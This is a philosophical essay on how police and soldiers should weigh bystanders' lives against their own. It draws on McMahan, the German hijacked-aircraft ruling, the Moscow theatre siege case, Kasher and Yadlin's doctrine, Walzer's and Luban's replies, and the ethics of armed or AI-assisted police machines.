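It can also seem unfair to expose people who have already suffered to more danger when others have been lucky. McMahan gives this concern some weight, but he allows rescuers to shift the danger to outsiders only if doing so significantly reduces the total expected harm to innocent people. He does not say how large the reduction must be to count as significant.

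Suppose a gunman is holding ten people in a flat and is likely to kill half of them. Police can blow in the front door, which gives each hostage a 5% chance of dying. Or they can blow a hole in the wall from the next flat, where ten neighbours who can't get out would face the same 5% risk instead. Either blast causes 0.5 expected deaths, so a utilitarian has no reason to prefer either. On McMahan's view the police should use the door, because that reduces each hostage's risk from 50% to 5%, whereas using the wall would endanger neighbours who had been safe. If only one neighbour were at home, using the wall would cause 0.05 expected deaths, and that reduction might be large enough to justify it.

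Someone in the same building as the gunman is not necessarily a beneficiary. A pupil behind a locked door in a distant wing may have a 1% chance of dying if police do nothing. If a police explosive raises that to 3%, she is an outsider, even though it lowers the average risk in the school. A shop customer who has drawn a gun to fight back may also be in more danger from the police than from the attacker.

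McMahan thinks rescuers should sometimes accept danger themselves rather than put it on the people they save. In his example, an officer has two ways to stop a gang from beating someone. The first is safe for the officer but injures the victim, though less badly than the gang would. The second spares the victim but gives the officer a smaller injury than the victim would have suffered. McMahan thinks the officer should accept the injury because taking risks is part of his job, while a passer-by with no such duty could choose the first option. The difference between killing and letting die is usually another reason not to harm the victim. Soldiers defending their own country have a further reason, which is their ties to the people they protect.

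This is why McMahan condemns NATO's tactics in Kosovo. He thinks its pilots could fairly have shifted some of the danger to the Albanians they were protecting, but they shifted all of it.

The same reasoning counts against the armed machine in the invented example. Sending the machine in would leave the people inside much safer than waiting would, so they are beneficiaries. But sending officers in would make them safer still, and the machine would kill several times as many bystanders as the officers' stray bullets. On McMahan's view, the officers would need a stronger reason to send the machine than their own safety.

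### The German ruling on hijacked aircraft

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small plane, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed without a fight. Partly because of this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law in 2005 that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane, but only if someone was going to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop it. Six people who often flew challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court declared it void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*.

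The court found that shooting down innocent passengers and crew violated their rights to life and human dignity. They were already helpless in the hijackers' hands, and the state would be treating them as "mere objects" in an operation to save others. The court considered several arguments for the law and rejected each of them:

- *Passengers accept the risk when they board.* The court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".
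- *They will die anyway.* A life has the same protection however little of it remains, and officials on the ground usually can't be sure that nobody on board will survive.
- *They have become part of the weapon.* This denies that they are human beings.
- *The state must protect the people on the ground.* It must, but only by means that the constitution allows, and it owes protection to the passengers as well.

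The court also doubted that ministers would know enough to decide. A pilots' association told it that interceptor crews can see little of what is happening inside a plane, and that people could usually only guess at the hijackers' aims until the end. A cabin crew organisation added that the situation on board could change within seconds.

The judges took a different view of planes carrying only attackers. They reasoned that killing attackers to stop them holds them responsible for what they have chosen to do, and that they can save themselves at any time by turning away. The court decided that attackers must also bear the consequences of any remaining uncertainty about their motives. This reasoning does not apply to someone a camera has wrongly identified as an attacker, because he has no plan to abandon and may not know that anyone suspects him. The law was still void for planes carrying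 only attackers, because the constitution did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons in this kind of emergency.

The ruling is probably stricter than double effect. The Federal Constitutional Court wrote that the state would kill the passengers as a means to save others, but shooting down an empty plane would protect the people on the ground just as well. A defender of double effect could therefore call the passengers' deaths a side effect, and a proportionate one if thousands of people were in danger below. The judges seem to object to knowingly killing people who cannot escape and gain nothing from it. In McMahan's terms, the passengers are not beneficiaries, because shooting down the plane does not improve their chances.

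### The Moscow theatre siege

On 23 October 2002 more than 40 armed Chechen separatists took over 900 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. They rigged the building with explosives, placed 18 suicide bombers among the hostages and demanded that Russian troops leave Chechnya. Early on the third morning, security forces pumped a narcotic gas into the auditorium and stormed it. They shot most of the suicide bombers while they were unconscious. More than 730 hostages got out, but 129 died, according to the investigators' count at the end of 2002. Three of the 129 died from gunshots.

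Survivors and relatives took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights. Russian experts blamed 125 of the deaths on poor health and the strain of the siege, and denied a direct link to the gas. The court found it "unthinkable" that so many people of different ages had died almost at once of existing illnesses, and concluded that the gas was a primary cause.

The court nevertheless accepted the decisions to storm the theatre and to use the gas. It normally asks whether lethal force was absolutely necessary, but here it gave the authorities more leeway on military questions because they had little time and no control inside the building. Negotiations had achieved little, and the bombs could have killed everyone. The relatives argued that the gas had struck hostages and attackers alike. The judges distinguished the case from the German ruling because the gas, though dangerous, was not supposed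 to kill and left the hostages "a high chance of survival". They also upheld the principle under which the court had earlier condemned Russia for using heavy weapons indiscriminately, including bombs dropped on a village full of civilians.

Unlike the passengers on a hijacked plane, the hostages in Moscow were the people the operation was meant to save. If the authorities were right about the bombs, the gas improved each hostage's chance of survival. The court's decision fits McMahan's distinction well, although the court did not use it.

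The European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the right to life by planning and conducting the rescue poorly, according to the summary in the Global Health and Human Rights Database. The judges examined this part more strictly because the authorities had about two days to prepare the medical response and controlled the area outside the theatre. Planners had expected wounds from bullets and explosions, so they reinforced the hospitals mainly with surgeons, but the victims needed specialists in poisoning. Most medics did not know about the gas until they arrived. One bus carried 22 people in critical condition with a single paramedic. One hospital received 213 victims in half an hour, while another, 20 metres from the theatre, took far fewer than planned. The court also found a violation in the way Russia investigated the deaths. In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017),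 it found that Russia had also failed to protect life in the 2004 hostage crisis in Beslan.

The distinction between storming and rescue matters when police send in a machine. A court may forgive a hard choice made in minutes, but a department that bought the machine months earlier had time to plan how medics would reach the people it might injure.

### When enough lives are at stake

An absolute limit is hard to defend when very many lives are at stake. If shooting down a plane with 20 passengers would save 50,000 people in a stadium, even many deontologists would hesitate to forbid it. *Threshold deontologists* hold that killing innocent people is wrong even when it would save somewhat more lives, but permissible when it would save enough.

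Walzer's "supreme emergency" is an example from war. As McMahan describes it, the danger can be so great that it overrides civilians' right not to be intentionally killed, even though they have not forfeited it. The German judges left open whether citizens might have to sacrifice their lives if an attack threatened to destroy the state itself, because the law before them covered lesser emergencies.

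The obvious objection to any threshold is that it is arbitrary. Suppose police may kill one innocent person to save 100 people but not to save 99. One more person in danger then makes a seriously wrong killing permissible, and it is hard to see why the hundredth person should make that difference. If only the total saved mattered, a fixed threshold would also have the strange result that police could kill 99 people to save 100 but could not kill one to save 99. Requiring police to save a certain number of people for each one they kill avoids that result, but someone still has to choose the number.

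Defenders of a threshold can reply that it is vague, like the number of grains that make a heap, but that some cases still fall clearly on either side. They can add that the law sets exact ages for voting and driving even though people don't change overnight. These replies explain why the exact number is uncertain or has to be fixed by convention, but not why it should be nearer 100 than 10,000. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust any precise figure, but a weaker reason to reject thresholds altogether, because anyone who cares about both rights and the number of lives at stake will accept the killing at some point.

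In most active shootings, the exact threshold would not matter. The attacks on the FBI's list for 2025 killed an average of 1.5 people each, so a threshold of 100, or even 20, would almost never be reached, and a threshold deontologist and an absolutist would usually give police the same advice. The threshold could matter in a siege on the scale of the Moscow theatre. Officials might also be tempted to overestimate how many people would die in such a siege, because a higher estimate would permit more harm to bystanders.

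### Programming the limits

A programmer has to turn a threshold that people can leave vague into a number or a rule. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) proposes equipping guns with software that would lock them whenever firing would be unethical. The paper calls this a blue-sky idea and offers two simple simulations to show that it is feasible.

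In one simulation, the software locks the gun of a man who is about to kill innocent people. In the other, it leaves a gun unlocked so that police can kill an attacker and save four officers. Both simulations use a formal language that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord described in 2017. The language can express what a person knows, intends and ought to do. A program called ShadowProver then tries to prove whether the shot is permissible.

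The program starts from a rule against killing, which forbids any act that would leave an innocent person unable to pursue any future goals. If it can prove that a shot breaks this rule, it locks the gun, unless it can also prove that the doctrine of double effect permits the shot. On an ordinary laptop, it took less than a second to prove that the attacker's gun must lock and three seconds to prove that the police gun must not. Three seconds is a long time for an officer under fire, though a faster computer would presumably take less time.

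The coded version of double effect closely follows the traditional conditions. The action must not be forbidden in itself, and its net benefit must exceed a fixed amount, called γ (gamma). The person must intend only the good effects, and the bad effects must not be the means to them. Someone has to choose γ, and any choice could be criticized as arbitrary. Exceeding γ does not remove the other conditions, so the software would still forbid using a bad effect as a means, however large the benefit.

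This creates a problem for the second simulation, because the police seem to save the four officers by killing the attacker. The software could avoid the problem by treating his death as a side effect of disabling him, as Aquinas might, or by not counting his death as a bad effect. The short paper does not explain which approach the software takes.

Bringsjord and colleagues also list the condition that the person would rather not have to act, which they take to mean the action is unavoidable. They leave this condition for future work because it requires difficult reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. Without it, the software cannot check whether a less harmful option was available, such as the two steps to the left that would take the woman out of the line of fire.

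The simulations assume most of what police would have to find out, including who is innocent, what each person intends and what each shot will do. The program needs these facts before it can prove anything. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that any software guarding a weapon would need information about people's intentions, but they do not show how it could get it. They also do not describe testing a case in which a bystander is behind the attacker or an identification is uncertain. If the software mistook a shop customer for the gunman, it could produce the same valid proof and leave the officer's gun unlocked.

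## The case for protecting officers and soldiers first

Moral limits on killing protect bystanders from the police. Officers and soldiers can fairly ask who protects them, since their commanders decide how much danger they face and they can't easily refuse it.

The philosopher Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, the general who then commanded Israel's College of National Defense, gave an influential answer in 2005. They led a team that wrote principles for fighting terrorism and presented them to the army's chief of staff. The principles rank the people whose lives a state should try to spare. Khalidi (2010), in *"The Most Moral Army in the World"?*, a critique of the doctrine, quotes the order, which runs roughly as follows:

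1. The state's own citizens who are not fighting.
2. Other people who are not involved in terrorism, in places under the state's effective control.
3. The state's own soldiers in combat.
4. Other people who are not involved in terrorism, in places outside the state's effective control.
5. People indirectly involved in terrorism.
6. People directly involved, whom soldiers may injure or kill as required.

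The dispute is mostly about the third and fourth places. The established view in the ethics of war is that soldiers should take more care to avoid harming civilians than to avoid casualties among themselves, whoever controls the area.

### The soldier as a citizen in uniform

The argument begins with the state's duty to protect its citizens' lives. A soldier is still a citizen, so the state needs a very good reason to endanger him. Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, imagine a soldier asking what justifies the risk he is about to take. If he is going to fight terrorists, the state can answer that he is defending his fellow citizens. But if his commanders increase that risk only to spare the terrorists' neighbours, they need another reason, and Kasher and Yadlin think nobody has given a convincing one.

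They compare two armies that obey the laws of war equally well. One belongs to a democracy that justifies each risk to its soldiers, and the other to a totalitarian state that treats them as cannon fodder. They argue that it would be absurd to find no moral difference between the two. They are right that a state can wrong its own soldiers, but the example doesn't show how to weigh that wrong against harm to foreign civilians, because both armies treat civilians the same way.

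Israel conscripts many of its soldiers, which makes the question more pressing. Kasher and Yadlin give volunteers a similar claim to protection, because agreeing to dangerous work does not mean agreeing to every danger an employer might impose.

The doctrine still requires soldiers to try to spare civilians, for instance by warning them, postponing an attack or using more precise weapons. Kasher and Yadlin deny that they want "zero risk" for soldiers, since ground combat is always dangerous. They object to exposing soldiers to extra danger solely to reduce harm to bystanders.

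In one of Kasher and Yadlin's examples, a terrorist is hiding in a building with civilians inside. The army could bomb the building, send infantry in to bring the civilians out, or use an armoured tractor to start knocking down the walls so that the civilians leave and the terrorist surrenders. Kasher and Yadlin choose the tractor because it spares the civilians without putting soldiers in much extra danger. Like the unarmed robot that distracts a gunman, the tractor removes most of the conflict between protecting soldiers and protecting civilians if it works. But it spares the civilians only if they can all get out before a wall falls on them.

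If the army had no tractor, Kasher and Yadlin would still not send in the infantry. The army would have to wait or bomb the building, and it could bomb only if the expected civilian deaths were proportionate to the military advantage. Kasher and Yadlin count the soldiers' safety as part of that advantage, which makes a bombing easier to justify. Lawyers disagree about how much weight soldiers' lives should have in the comparison, and *Do Soldiers' Lives Matter?* (2012) sets out five positions.

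Kasher and Yadlin rank soldiers above foreign civilians only where the state lacks effective control. They argue that the state is not responsible there for terrorists living among other people, so it need not endanger its soldiers to separate the two groups. Khalidi replies that not having put the victim there doesn't excuse harming them. A driver who speeds through a crowd can't defend himself by saying he didn't gather the crowd. The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer similarly answered in The New York Review of Books that soldiers always control the risks they impose.

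Khalidi also questions the 2005 paper's claim that a soldier's life is as precious as anyone else's. If it is, soldiers and civilians should have equal weight and v would be 1, which can't explain why soldiers come ahead of some civilians.

Khalidi thinks the ranking influenced Israel's offensive in Gaza in 2008–09. He quotes a brigade commander who told his troops to complete the mission first, then protect soldiers' lives and finally minimise the damage to civilians. An anonymous soldier recalled a battalion commander telling his men to shoot if they were unsure. Khalidi admits that such reports don't prove the doctrine caused anyone's conduct. An order to shoot when unsure also contradicts the principles, which require reliable and convincing evidence that someone is involved in terrorism. Still, soldiers under fire may remember a ranking more easily than its conditions.

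### The same ranking in a school shooting

In a school shooting, most pupils and teachers are citizens of the state, so the ranking puts them first. Any foreign pupils or teachers come second, because the state controls the area. Police officers come third, if they take the soldiers' place in the ranking.

Kasher and Yadlin accepted this in their 2009 letter to The New York Review of Books. Margalit and Walzer had asked what the army should do if the Lebanese group Hezbollah captured a place inside Israel. Kasher and Yadlin replied that such cases require police action with "no legitimate collateral damage". They held that a state has effective control of a place if it can impose its will there, even if it must fight to do so. By that definition, a gunman who holds a school does not end the state's control of it.

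Most school shootings would fall outside the doctrine. Kasher and Yadlin define terrorism as violence meant to frighten a population into political or ideological change, and many school gunmen have no such aim. But it would be strange to give pupils less protection from police bullets because the gunman has no political aim.

The ranking therefore counts against the armed machine in the invented example, because the machine protects officers at the bystanders' expense. Applied strictly, the ranking would even require officers to accept a large danger to spare bystanders a tiny one, and would forbid them to risk the shot at the gunman with a woman crouching behind him. Kasher and Yadlin don't say in their short letter whether they would accept this. Either way, anyone who wants police to use the armed machine for the officers' sake needs a different argument.

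### Why police trainers put officers first

American police recruits often hear that their first duty is to go home at the end of the shift. A text from the martial-arts publisher YMAA supports this with a saying from army medical training, "A dead medic never saved anybody." According to the text, an injured officer can't help anyone, and his colleagues then have to rescue him too.

This is true, but it rarely justifies waiting while a gunman is killing people. Suppose he is killing one person a minute. A lone officer could stop him after one minute, and a team could stop him after four. If the gunman disables the officer, the team needs five minutes. If the officer's chance of being disabled is one in five, going in at once leads to an average of 1.8 bystander deaths (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5), compared with four if he waits. Waiting leads to fewer bystander deaths only if his chance of being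 disabled is above 75%. If a disabled officer always dies, and his death counts the same as a bystander's, the threshold is 60%, assuming the team loses nobody.

These numbers are invented, but the result depends mainly on how fast people are dying. In Police Magazine's *Rethinking Active Shooter Response*, the police instructor J.D. Lightfoot puts the rate in the 2007 Virginia Tech attack at about two deaths a minute, though he notes that official reports differ. If the gunman has stopped killing and nobody needs urgent medical care, waiting may cause no more deaths, and the case for protecting the officer is much stronger.

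An officer who is shot may also save people. Another Police Magazine article argues that a school attacker has to turn his attention to the officer, which gives other police a few seconds to get in. But a commander should not give an officer's life extra weight because of the people he could still save in the building. In the formula L = B + vO, B already includes people who die because the gunman disabled an officer, so raising v to account for them would count those deaths twice. An officer might save other people later in his career, but a surgeon among the hostages might too.

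A fairer argument is that officers agreed to dangerous work but not to unlimited danger. Police and soldiers may both have to risk their lives. Soldiers in combat are legitimate targets simply because of their status, as *When you have to shoot, shoot* notes, but nobody has a right to shoot a police officer for being one. A commander who sends officers through a door without checking for a safer entrance wrongs them, even if they volunteered for the job.

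That doesn't mean they may refuse the danger the job is meant to involve. In a fact sheet on active-shooter training, the COPS Office says officers should be willing to go in knowing they may be killed, "because it is your job". It ranks community members first, officers second and the attacker last. In Situational Awareness Matters' *Active Shooter Part 1*, an officer writes that his instructors also put hostages and other civilians ahead of officers. He found this hard to get used to because he had always learned that officer safety came first.

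Blair and Duron explain that ALERRT teaches officers to keep moving past innocent people until they have stopped the attacker, and then to treat the wounded.

Lightfoot tries to reconcile the two rules. He says that losing officers is never acceptable, but that sending one in alone is not a sacrifice. The officer usually has better training, weapons and body armour than the attacker, and more police are coming. Those advantages only reduce the risk, so a department that sends officers in accepts that some of them will die, even if it never intends to lose any particular officer.

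Some police also worry that a force that risks its members' lives too freely will not be able to recruit. That would be a serious problem, but American departments have for years expected officers to enter active shootings immediately. According to Blair and Duron, ALERRT alone has trained more than 130,000 officers from over 9,000 agencies. That figure doesn't show how many people decided against joining, but active shootings account for little of the danger in police work, so a duty to enter probably adds little to the risk over a whole career.

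Critics of officer-first training are mostly concerned with ordinary police work. In *Law Enforcement's "Warrior" Problem* (2015), Stoughton argues that police should see themselves as guardians rather than warriors. He proposes training officers more in tactical restraint and requiring them to meet the public outside of enforcement. In *Principled Policing* (2016), he makes protecting civilians from unnecessary harm and indignity the main goal of policing, though he accepts that officers must sometimes act as warriors. Chuck Jordan, then police chief of Tulsa, Oklahoma, answered the 2015 essay in a newspaper article, which Police Magazine reported under the headline *Sometimes Police Must Be Warriors to Be Guardians*.

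The two sides differ less over active shooters than these labels suggest. On an ordinary call, keeping away from a man with a knife protects both him and the officer, because it gives the officer time to try something other than shooting, but in an active shooting it protects only the officer. Someone can therefore favour restraint on most calls and immediate entry when a gunman is killing people, because both protect people other than the officer.

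### A person's permission to favour his own life

None of these arguments explains why an officer might be allowed to value his own life more than a stranger's. Philosophers who defend such a permission call it *agent-relative* because it depends on who is acting. For example, a father may save his own daughter from drowning instead of two strangers, but a passer-by has no such reason to choose her. Some philosophers think people may similarly favour their own lives.

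In *Killing in Self-Defense* (2009), Jonathan Quong uses this idea to explain why people may sometimes kill someone who threatens them through no fault of his own. In a standard example, a villain throws an innocent man down a well. The falling man will crush the person at the bottom unless that person destroys him with a ray gun. Neither deserves to die, and neither death is better from an impartial point of view. Quong thinks the person at the bottom may still fire because he may give his own life special weight.

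Michael Otsuka rejected such killings in *Killing the Innocent in Self-Defense* (1994). The falling man is not responsible for the danger he poses, so Otsuka sees no moral difference between killing him and killing an innocent bystander. Since people may not kill a bystander to save themselves, he argues, they may not kill the falling man either. McMahan also thinks that innocent people who pose a threat keep their right not to be killed.

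Quong accepts that people may not use someone else's body to save themselves, for example as a shield. This limit matters because most bystanders in a shooting threaten nobody. Even if Quong is right about the falling man, an officer could not pull a pupil in front of himself to stop a bullet. Nor does it follow that he could set off a bomb near hostages, although their bodies would not be the means of saving him. McMahan's example of the woman and the two strangers showed that permission to let people die does not include permission to kill them.

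The permission could matter more in cases of mistaken identity. Suppose a shop customer mistakes a plain-clothes officer for the gunman and is about to shoot him. Like the falling man, the customer is not to blame, because his mistake is honest. Quong's argument would support the officer's use of lethal force against him if the officer had no other way to survive. If the customer only seems to be aiming at the officer, there is no real threat, and the officer has to show that he had good reasons to believe there was one.

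An officer's job also limits how far he may favour himself. If his duty is to go through a door, he can't stay outside just because he values his own life more than a pupil's, although a parent waiting in the car park might be allowed to.

### Whether a machine can use the permission

A person can use a robot in self-defence, as he can a pistol, even though the robot has no life of its own to favour. If an officer trapped behind a car uses a robot to fire at a man who is shooting at him, the robot is his tool and the permission to fire is his own. A remote pilot three streets away is in no danger, so when he fires to protect that officer, he acts as a third party. If software advises the pilot to fire, that gives him no permission he lacked before.

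This makes no difference if the target really is the attacker. A man who is trying to murder people has no right to be left alone, so a third party can use necessary and proportionate force against him without favouring anyone. The distinction matters when the force will harm an innocent person. In the well example, a passer-by at the top sees two innocent people, one of whom will die. If only the person at the bottom may favour his own life, the passer-by needs some other reason to kill the falling man. A pilot watching the shop customer aim at the officer would be in a similar position.

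One possible reason for protecting someone first is a close relationship with them. In *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* (2013), Seth Lazar argues that people have strong duties to protect those they are close to, such as family and friends. He thinks soldiers can act on these duties on behalf of their community, and that the duties can sometimes outweigh the rights of people they must kill to win a just war. But he denies that this permits them to kill civilians intentionally.

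Police officers often have close ties to each other too, so a pilot might feel bound to protect a colleague before a stranger. His public role makes it harder for him to act on that feeling. A dispatcher with one ambulance can't send it to a friend if a stranger needs it more urgently. Similarly, a pilot who works for the city is supposed to protect its residents, and he can't treat a pupil's life as less important just because he has never met her.

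In 2005, Kasher and Yadlin also appealed to special ties, arguing that people owe more help to relatives, friends and fellow citizens. Khalidi accepts that a state may offer its citizens schooling or health care that it doesn't offer foreigners, but denies that this entitles it to expose foreign civilians to more danger than its own soldiers. The same distinction applies to police. A city may buy its officers better body armour than it gives anyone else, because the armour doesn't endanger bystanders, but this doesn't entitle it to protect officers with a bomb that endangers hostages.

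An officer might be able to pass his permission to defend himself on to the pilot, but he can't pass on a permission he doesn't have. It seems reasonable that a bodyguard may do some of what his client could do in self-defence. If so, the pilot might be allowed to shoot the customer who is about to kill the officer. But if the officer may not kill a hostage to save himself, the pilot may not kill the hostage for him, even if the officer clearly asks him to.

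This is harder to apply to an AI-assisted system, because engineers and police managers make some of the choices months before anyone is in danger. For example, they may have to decide how high the software's confidence score must be before it labels a person "armed". With a lower threshold, the software will detect more real gunmen but also mislabel more people who are holding a phone or nothing at all. An officer who sees a possible gun may have a personal reason to protect himself first. The engineer choosing the threshold is in no danger and doesn't know who will live or die because of it, so he can't rely on self-defence. He and the department need reasons that people the software might wrongly label could also accept.

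## The case for making officers and soldiers accept more risk

Bystanders can fairly ask for more than an assurance that nobody intends to hurt them, and Michael Walzer made that demand for civilians in war in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Under the usual doctrine of double effect, soldiers may cause proportionate civilian deaths that they foresee but don't intend. Walzer thought this was too lenient. As Luban (2011) explains in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, a soldier could escape blame by concentrating on the military target and then doing exactly what he would have done anyway. Walzer therefore adds that soldiers must also try to keep civilian deaths as low as possible, and accept some risk to themselves to do so.

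Walzer's example is Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who had to throw grenades into the cellars of a French village in case German soldiers were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first because there might be civilians inside, even though any Germans could then come out shooting. At one cellar nobody answered two shouts, and he and another soldier were about to pull the pins when a young woman came up the steps. Her family had been too frightened to reply. Walzer thinks people should expect this of any soldier and does not consider it heroic.

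Walzer also limits the risk soldiers must accept. He thinks they have done enough when any further danger would almost certainly ruin the mission or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated. In 1943 the Allies wanted to destroy a plant in occupied Norway that could have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. They sent commandos instead of bombers, partly to spare Norwegian civilians. Thirty-four men died in the first attempt, and the second succeeded without casualties. When the Germans resumed production under much tighter security, American planes bombed the plant and killed 22 civilians. Walzer thinks the bombing was justifiable by then, but would not have been at the start.

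### Whether it matters whose civilians they are

Margalit and Walzer (2009), in *Israel*, an essay against Kasher and Yadlin's doctrine, argued that soldiers owe this care to all civilians equally. Luban retells their main argument, which imagines that Hezbollah has seized a kibbutz in northern Israel and the Israeli army has to retake it. Hezbollah is holding one of four groups there:

- Israeli residents
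- foreign volunteers who support Israel
- foreign protesters who oppose its policies
- Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah brought in as human shields after the residents had left

The four cases differ only in the nationality or political views of the civilians. Margalit and Walzer think neither affects how much danger soldiers may put civilians in, so the army must take the same risks in all four. In their view, only the distinction between combatants and noncombatants matters. If soldiers come under fire from a rooftop, for example, they should try to get close enough to see who is in the building or to aim at the fighters directly, instead of pulling back and calling in an air strike.

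Sloane, in *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality*, objects that this standard depends on how well an army treats its own people. North Korea's government might expose its own civilians to terrible danger, but that would not entitle it to do the same to South Koreans. He adds that no army has ever met the standard. If the civilians in Kosovo had been American or western European, he argues, NATO would almost certainly have sent in ground troops instead of relying on air strikes.

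The North Korean example is a good reason to set a minimum level of care that doesn't depend on a state's own habits. The Kosovo example is less persuasive as a moral objection, because NATO may have valued Serb and Albanian lives too little. Sloane uses it to argue against treating the standard as law, where it is more persuasive because the law of war depends partly on what states will accept.

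Sloane also thinks that states may favour their own citizens to some degree. Margalit and Walzer partly agree. In their reply in The New York Review of Books, they say a state may risk soldiers' lives to rescue its own citizens, as Israel did at Entebbe in Uganda in 1976, without owing foreigners the same rescue. But they deny that an army may take less care to avoid killing foreigners.

### How much danger soldiers may pass on

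Luban tries to be more exact about how much risk soldiers should take. He compares fighting from house to house in a city, with soldiers holding their fire when civilians are present, to destroying buildings from a distance. The second method is safer for soldiers and more dangerous for civilians. He divides the extra danger to civilians by the danger the soldiers avoid, and calls the result the *risk transfer ratio*. In the formula L = B + vO, this is the increase in B divided by the decrease in O, so the second method has the lower loss only when the ratio is below v.

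The argument starts from the premise that soldiers' and civilians' lives are equally valuable. Luban thinks it is therefore wrong for soldiers to impose a larger danger on civilians to spare themselves a smaller one, because doing so treats the soldiers' lives as more valuable.

He invents some figures for Frank Richards. A warning saves any civilians in the cellar, but if Germans are there instead, it gives them a 50% chance of killing or injuring Richards. Without a warning, the grenade kills or injures everyone inside, and Richards is safe. The ratio depends on how often the cellars contain Germans. For simplicity, the table counts one civilian in each cellar that has no Germans.

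| Occupied cellars with Germans | Added risk to Richards if he shouts | Added risk to a civilian if he doesn't | Risk transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 90% | 18 |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 45% | 10% | 0.22 |

Luban gives 20 for the first row, because he allows for the chance that there are no Germans in the cellar but not for the chance that there are no civilians. Correcting this doesn't affect his conclusion, because the ratio stays above one until two-thirds of the cellars contain Germans. He also warns that people overestimate small risks because they imagine meeting the enemy and forget to ask how often the enemy is there.

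The ratio isn't enough by itself, because a soldier's risk can be too high even when the risk to civilians is higher. Luban thinks a 50% chance of death or injury would be too much to ask of Richards, but that 5% might not be. A soldier who took a 5% risk at each of 14 cellars, though, would have about an even chance of death or injury. This is a good reason to judge the danger over a whole operation, as Walzer does when he asks whether soldiers could repeat a mission.

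If equality were the only consideration, soldiers could refuse to take on a larger danger to spare civilians a smaller one. Luban thinks they must sometimes accept it, partly because they create the danger. Someone who loses control of explosives while blasting rock shouldn't run away and leave bystanders in danger, even if the accident wasn't her fault. He also thinks risk is central to some professions, including policing and firefighting. Four American army officers who teach ethics told him that soldiers must accept some extra risk to spare civilians, although he admits they are a small and unrepresentative sample.

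Luban argues that soldiers must take as much care to avoid harming foreign civilians as their own, just as a driver has to be as careful abroad as at home. An army's special duty to its own people is to protect them from the enemy's violence, so in his view it doesn't justify taking fewer risks to spare foreigners from the army's own violence. He also finds it odd to put soldiers ahead of foreign civilians because the soldiers are citizens, since a foreign mercenary in the same army would then owe those civilians more care than a citizen soldier does.

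Governments sometimes say they must keep military casualties very low or voters will stop supporting a just war. Luban rejects this as a reason to endanger more civilians. Accepting it would allow an army to kill more foreign civilians if its own public was less willing to tolerate losses.

He leaves it to people who know combat to decide how far below one the ratio must be before soldiers may choose the safer method. He accepts that soldiers need not take suicidal risks, but thinks they should call off the operation when they can protect themselves only by exposing civilians to a larger danger.

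Police can't easily follow that last piece of advice in a school shooting, because the gunman will go on killing. In the invented example, sending the armed machine instead of officers has a ratio of 0.75, which equality alone would permit. But the machine itself would kill more bystanders than the officers' stray bullets would. If Luban is right that people have a special duty to control the dangers they create, this difference is a reason to send the officers, though his argument doesn't establish how strong a reason it is.

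### The dispute over "some risk"

In their 2009 letter to The New York Review of Books, Kasher and Yadlin claimed to accept Walzer's version of double effect but said a "cost" to soldiers need not put them in danger. In Gaza, Israel had dropped leaflets, fired nonlethal warning shots and made more than 150,000 warning calls. Margalit and Walzer answered that some people never leave, because they are old or sick, are caring for someone who is, or have nowhere to go. An army has to find out who is still there, which will probably endanger soldiers. The silent family in Frank Richards's cellar shows how a warning can fail even when the people who hear it are not involved in the fighting.

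Another letter in The New York Review of Books objected that death and injury are occupational risks for professional soldiers but not for conscripts. This objection doesn't apply to American police officers, who all chose the job.

By 2016 much of the dispute was about what "some risk" means. Kasher and Yadlin complained that Walzer wanted soldiers to do their best to minimise civilian deaths, which might require extreme risk, but also to accept only "some risk", which suggests a moderate level. If every commander chose his own level of risk, soldiers' lives would depend on his personal values, and units that have to work together might follow different rules. Kasher and Yadlin also doubted that soldiers could take extra risks without harming the mission, since separating terrorists from their neighbours reveals the soldiers' positions and loses them the advantage of surprise.

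Walzer (2016), in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, agreed that "some risk" gives no precise guidance, but said it would be presumptuous for philosophers to offer any from their offices. In his view, officers have to ask whether they could carry out the mission while killing fewer civilians, and whether the danger to their own men would be acceptable. He argued that Kasher and Yadlin also need an acceptable range of risk, because they require attacks to be proportionate and the attack that is safest for soldiers is sometimes disproportionate.

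That reply works only if the army has to attack. Kasher and Yadlin could say that soldiers should wait whenever the safe attack would be disproportionate. But if the enemy is firing at civilians, waiting also leads to deaths, and the state still has to decide who should bear the danger.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Kasher and Yadlin accept that soldiers must actively intend not to harm civilians, and that an army should try to reduce the harm even when an attack is proportionate. Walzer accepts that governments must give soldiers reasons for the risks they take, and that terrorists who hide among civilians bear the main responsibility for the civilian deaths. They still disagree about whether sparing foreign civilians can justify extra danger to a soldier. Walzer thinks this is one of the reasons a government can rightly give soldiers.

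### The priority of life in police training

Police have less reason to disagree about this, because they enter a school to save the people inside. Walzer contrasts firefighters, whose main job is to rescue people, with soldiers, whose main job is to win. In an active shooting, a police officer's job is closer to a firefighter's.

Many American police trainers use a ranking called the *priority of life*, which puts hostages and other bystanders first, then officers, then the attacker. The National Tactical Officers Association, which trains SWAT teams, teaches a version of it, and the COPS Office uses the same order in its advice on active shooters. Trainers who tell recruits that their first duty is to get home safely are in effect rejecting this ranking.

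Someone can also accept the general idea but object to a fixed order. Like Kasher and Yadlin's ranking, a fixed order sets no limit on the danger officers must accept to spare a bystander. Neither Walzer nor Luban would require unlimited risk. Giving officers' lives a lower weight instead of a lower rank, with v between zero and one, sets a limit.

The ranking also depends on knowing who everyone is. A shop customer who has drawn a gun to fight back belongs at the top, but he drops to the bottom if police or their software mistake him for the attacker.

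After Columbine, police switched from waiting for a tactical team to entering immediately, which fits the ranking. Waiting still makes sense when a hostage-taker wants to bargain, because negotiators usually benefit from more time, but it works badly against someone who is killing people.

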